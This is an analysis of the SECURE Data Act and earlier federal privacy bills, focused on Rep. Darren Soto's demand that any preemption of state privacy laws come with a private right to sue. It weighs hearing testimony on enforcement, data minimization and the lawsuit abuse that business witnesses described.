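An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, Bracken reported in *Consumer product regulators would get AI assist from House bill*. The new bill was referred in the Senate on July 15, 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025). Two months later, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a companion bill. The Office of Senator John Curtis' summary, *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025),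 presents it as a way to get ahead of scams and unsafe products. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Senate had voted on either version.

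## Soto on a national privacy law: preemption only with a right to sue

Soto has been more specific about his terms for preemption in privacy law than in AI law. In May 2025 he wanted a national AI law but did not say whether it should override stricter state rules. On June 3, 2026, at a subcommittee hearing on a Republican privacy bill, he accepted that Congress might preempt state privacy laws if it also gave people a private right of action, which would let them sue a company that breaks the law instead of waiting for a government agency to act. His remarks appear in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (2026).

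### The bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress had already come close to that combination. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have created national privacy rights, required data minimization and preempted state privacy laws with some exceptions, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the June hearing that the bill also contained a compromise on private suits, which focused on injunctive relief (court orders to do or stop doing something) and actual damages (compensation for provable losses). The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022.

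The full House never voted on the bill, largely because Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, objected to overriding the protections in California's 2018 law, the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law. Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* presents her stand as an example of the saying that all politics is local. Bilirakis had this bill in mind in 2025 when he told Soto that Democratic leaders, too, had blocked privacy legislation.

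Two years later, the chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees, Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Maria Cantwell, both of Washington State, drafted the American Privacy Rights Act. A House subcommittee approved it on May 23, 2024. The full committee scheduled a markup for June 27 but cancelled it and never voted on the bill.

This time much of the resistance came from Republicans. Soto has said their leaders stopped the bill at the last second. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, conceded at the 2026 hearing that agreement had been difficult "even among members on the same side of the aisle". Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, complained that the committee had considered limits on data collection equivalent to Europe's. Democrats from states with strong privacy laws also remained a problem. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed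 after lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption.

### The SECURE Data Act

Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, on April 21, 2026, after a working group of committee Republicans spent 15 months on it. The committee's Democrats had no part in drafting it, according to IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*. The bill closely resembles many states' existing privacy laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* notes.

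The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would let people see, correct or delete the personal data a company holds about them, and take a copy elsewhere. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and fully automated decisions that deny them health care, housing or a job.

A company would need a person's consent before handling sensitive data. This category includes:

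- racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, sexual orientation, and citizenship or immigration status
- physical and mental health diagnoses
- genetic and biometric data that identify a person
- any personal data collected from someone under 16
- location data accurate to within 1,750 feet.

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce these rules. Before taking action, they would have to notify the company in writing and wait 45 days. If the company corrected the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, the law would treat the violation as if it had never happened. Otherwise, an attorney general could ask a federal court to stop the practice and award damages to the state's residents. Individuals would have no right to sue under the act.

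The bill would also bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that the Supreme Court has described this form of preemption as deliberately expansive. EPIC listed hundreds of state laws that it thought the bill could displace, including laws on robocalls and children's online safety. Fitzgerald thought the bill could even end longstanding claims for invasion of privacy under judge-made common law. Courts would have to decide how far the wording reached. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would at least replace the state laws it removed with federal rules.

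The bill has made little progress. It was examined at the June hearing, but at the end of August LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the April referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees as the latest action. In late September, IAPP's Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". By early December there was no sign that either committee had voted on the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it.

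*Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that neither party could pass a privacy law without votes from the other, whoever won the midterm elections.

### Soto's terms

At the hearing, Soto recalled going to the mall as a child, when stores did not collect his biometric data or learn his religion. Online, he said, every transaction leaves "a long trail of breadcrumbs", and Americans want to own and control that information. He called the bill's list of sensitive data "a good list". His summary of the list included calendar data, which the bill's definition does not mention.

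He also accepted the main reason for preemption. "I get it. This is interstate commerce", he said, since the internet crosses state lines.

Soto objected to the enforcement, which he compared to "a tiger without teeth". If Congress preempts state law, it may also block claims that people could have brought in state court. If it doesn't replace them with a federal claim, people lose that remedy. Soto therefore wanted "a strong cause of action and preemption together", and warned that adopting one without the other could have unintended consequences.

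He also worried about leaving so much to the attorneys general. Some would pursue companies more aggressively than others, and he doubted that their offices could handle thousands of complaints. The country would go from "a patchwork of laws in the states to a patchwork of enforcement", he argued in reply to supporters who had offered the bill as a cure for the patchwork.

Soto understated the FTC's power under the bill. He said the commission could not protect personal data and could only refer matters to attorneys general. But the House text would let it enforce everything except the civil rights section. His point was sound on civil rights. If someone alleged that a company had used data to discriminate illegally, the commission would have to pass the complaint to another agency with authority to act.

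Soto's minimum for a right to sue was injunctive relief and attorney's fees. People needed to be able to get their information taken down, he said, and most could not afford to hire a lawyer over a personal data violation. He was open to debate on anything beyond that, including whether people should receive compensation at all. The compromise that the committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022 also covered actual damages.

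He wanted an exception for small businesses too, and mentioned barbershops, general stores and restaurants. Fitzgerald suggested that Congress allow private suits only against companies above a certain revenue, or only against those that collect more than a certain amount of personal data.

The bill already has such thresholds for its general duties. It would cover companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue. It would also cover companies that handle data on at least 100,000 people and earn a quarter or more of their revenue from selling it. Soto's barbershop would almost certainly fall below both thresholds. Congress could use the same thresholds for private suits, or set higher ones.

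### The case against private suits

Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, gave the subcommittee the main evidence against private suits. He said law firms had filed more than 4,600 cases, more than 3,000 of them in California, claiming that ordinary website tools such as cookies amounted to wiretapping under state laws. One plaintiff had filed 30 suits against roofers, plumbers and similar businesses, and another had filed 38 against companies including Marriott and HP.

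Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said small businesses often settled for $10,000 or $15,000 because fighting the case was harder. Tyler Bridegan, who ran privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general until the end of 2025, said the plaintiff's lawyer offers to settle for less than the company would have to pay its own lawyers to respond. The lawyer can then do the same to other companies, he said, whether or not anyone suffered real harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* likewise argues that such suits enrich lawyers and provide little relief to consumers.

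Soto's terms partly address this. A small business exception would protect most of the roofers and plumbers on Fulcher's list, though not Marriott or HP. Plaintiffs would also have less to demand without damages. Because the wiretapping cases rest on state laws, broad preemption might end many of them. Businesses could then face a narrower federal claim instead.

But removing damages would not necessarily stop cheap settlements. Bridegan said the same thing happens with suits over whether websites are accessible to people with disabilities. The federal law behind those suits, the Americans with Disabilities Act, is very close to Soto's minimum: it lets private plaintiffs win court orders and attorney's fees from businesses, but not damages. Some states add damages, but even without them, a company may find it cheaper to settle than to pay its own lawyers and risk paying the plaintiff's. If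 Congress adopted Soto's terms, it would probably need further safeguards, which Soto did not discuss, such as limits on fees when the company quickly deletes the data.

Supporters of the bill also argued that public enforcement can be effective without private suits. Bridegan said Texas had more than once recovered over a billion dollars using laws that require consent, and that no other state had ever recovered that much from one company. He expected companies to take compliance more seriously under a federal law because they could face action by 50 states and the FTC.

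The Texas cases show that a determined attorney general can win more than any individual plaintiff is likely to. They also support Soto's worry about uneven enforcement, since Bridegan himself said no other state has matched them. The bill would let an attorney general sue only on behalf of that state's residents, so a large recovery in Texas would not compensate anyone in Florida. Fitzgerald said some states have only two or three lawyers working on privacy, and that one case against a major company could occupy them for five years.

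Bridegan said that when Texas opened an online complaint system, ten complaints arrived by the next day. One came from a person in Laredo who wanted a fast food chain to offer a way to delete personal data. Bridegan said he would not have investigated that company first. An attorney general with limited staff has good reason to pursue the largest violations first, but the person in Laredo may then wait indefinitely. A right to seek a court order would be most useful in cases like this one.

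Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, and Bridegan disagreed about the effect of the bill's 45-day correction period. Mullin cited a Texas lawsuit alleging that a company had gathered location data from more than 45 million people, which insurers then used in setting premiums. He said the company could escape any penalty under the bill by fixing the problem in time. Bridegan said that Texas has a 30-day correction period, and that his office had concluded a company could not correct this kind of conduct, because deleting data does not undo collecting it without consent. He thought the period mainly helps companies with technical faults, such as missing language in a privacy policy.

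His reading is sensible, but the bill does not define what counts as correcting a violation. Companies could argue for a more lenient reading, and a less aggressive attorney general might accept it.

Watts pointed out that state privacy laws had not included a private right of action either. Soto acknowledged this about Kentucky, Texas and his own state, Florida, and Fitzgerald conceded that proposals for private suits had struggled in state legislatures. This is good evidence that private suits are politically difficult, even in states where both parties supported a privacy law. But it does not fully answer Soto, because a state that leaves private suits out of its privacy statute may still allow people to sue on other grounds, as he said Florida does. The federal bill could take those claims away.

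### A Floridian's location data

For example, a woman in Orlando might install a weather app that collects her precise location and sells it to a data broker without her consent.

By Soto's account, current Florida law would not let her sue under the state's privacy statute. She could try one of three common law claims (appropriation, intrusion, or public disclosure of private facts), but none clearly fits. Appropriation usually concerns the use of someone's name or likeness, and selling data to one broker may not count as making it public. Intrusion looks more promising, but she would have to find a lawyer willing to take the case and persuade a court that collecting the data was seriously offensive. The attorney general could act under the privacy statute only if it covered both the company and the sale.

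**Under the SECURE Data Act,** if the app company were large enough, it would have broken the law by handling her location data without consent. She could tell the company to delete the data, and it would have 45 days to respond, or 90 in complicated cases. If it refused, she could appeal to the company itself, then complain to the FTC or Florida's attorney general. If neither acted, she would have no way to enforce her rights under the act, and the company might argue that the act had preempted her common law claims as well.

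**Under the same bill with Soto's minimum added,** she could ask a court to order the company to stop selling her location and delete the data it held. If she won, the company would pay her lawyer, assuming Congress wrote the fee rule that way. She would receive no money for what had already happened. Soto did not say whether the company should first have 45 days to correct the violation, which could prevent many lawsuits.

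The broker would be harder to deal with. The woman might not know which company had bought her data, and the House text would let a company that got the data from someone else respond to a deletion request by stopping most uses of the data instead of erasing it. A court enforcing the act could not order the broker to do more than the act required, so Soto's remedy might not achieve one of his own aims, letting people take their information down.

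### Pallone's higher standard

Pallone wanted stronger rights as well as stronger enforcement. In Pallone (2026), *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, he argued that a national law should protect people better than even the strictest state law does, instead of imposing "a weak ceiling". He also wanted:

- limits on how companies collect and use data, so that the burden does not fall on consumers
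- a way to opt out of all data brokers and of websites that sell data, without contacting each one
- legal remedies for people whose data companies misuse
- protection against discrimination, and the strongest possible safeguards for children and teenagers.

Data minimization was central to his objection. The bill would limit companies to the data they need for the purposes they disclose. Pallone and Fitzgerald argued that a company could get around this by disclosing more purposes. The 2022 and 2024 bills would instead have limited collection to what was necessary for the product or service a person had requested. Bridegan answered that the consent rule largely serves the same purpose for sensitive data, because a company that collects it without consent breaks the law whether or not it needed the data. Other data, including much of a person's shopping and browsing history, would still be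 subject only to the weaker limit.

Pallone's standard would be hard for Republicans to accept. Obernolte, who helped write the bill, told Fitzgerald that its drafters had aimed for a position "somewhere in the middle" of the state laws. He noted that most states had no comprehensive privacy law, so the bill would give their residents rights they lacked. Fitzgerald replied that many companies already offer access and deletion to people in every state. But companies can withdraw rights they offer voluntarily, so Obernolte was right that a legal guarantee would be an improvement for people in states without a comprehensive law.

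Under the SECURE Data Act, people in states with stronger laws could lose protections they already use. Fitzgerald said about 300,000 Californians had used a single state system in the first five months of 2026 to ask data brokers to delete their information. The bill would require only a study of ways to opt out universally. Kim Schrier said it would also override Washington State's stricter law on health data, and Pallone said it would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive information.

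Soto did not raise any of these laws, ask for a stronger limit on data collection, or say that federal law must exceed the best state protections. He and Pallone both rejected the bill as written, and both wanted people to have legal remedies. But a revised bill that kept the same rights and preemption, and let people sue for a court order and attorney's fees, would meet the minimum Soto described and still fall well short of Pallone's. Soto called those remedies "absolutely critical" to stronger preemption, but he did not say they would be enough to win his vote.
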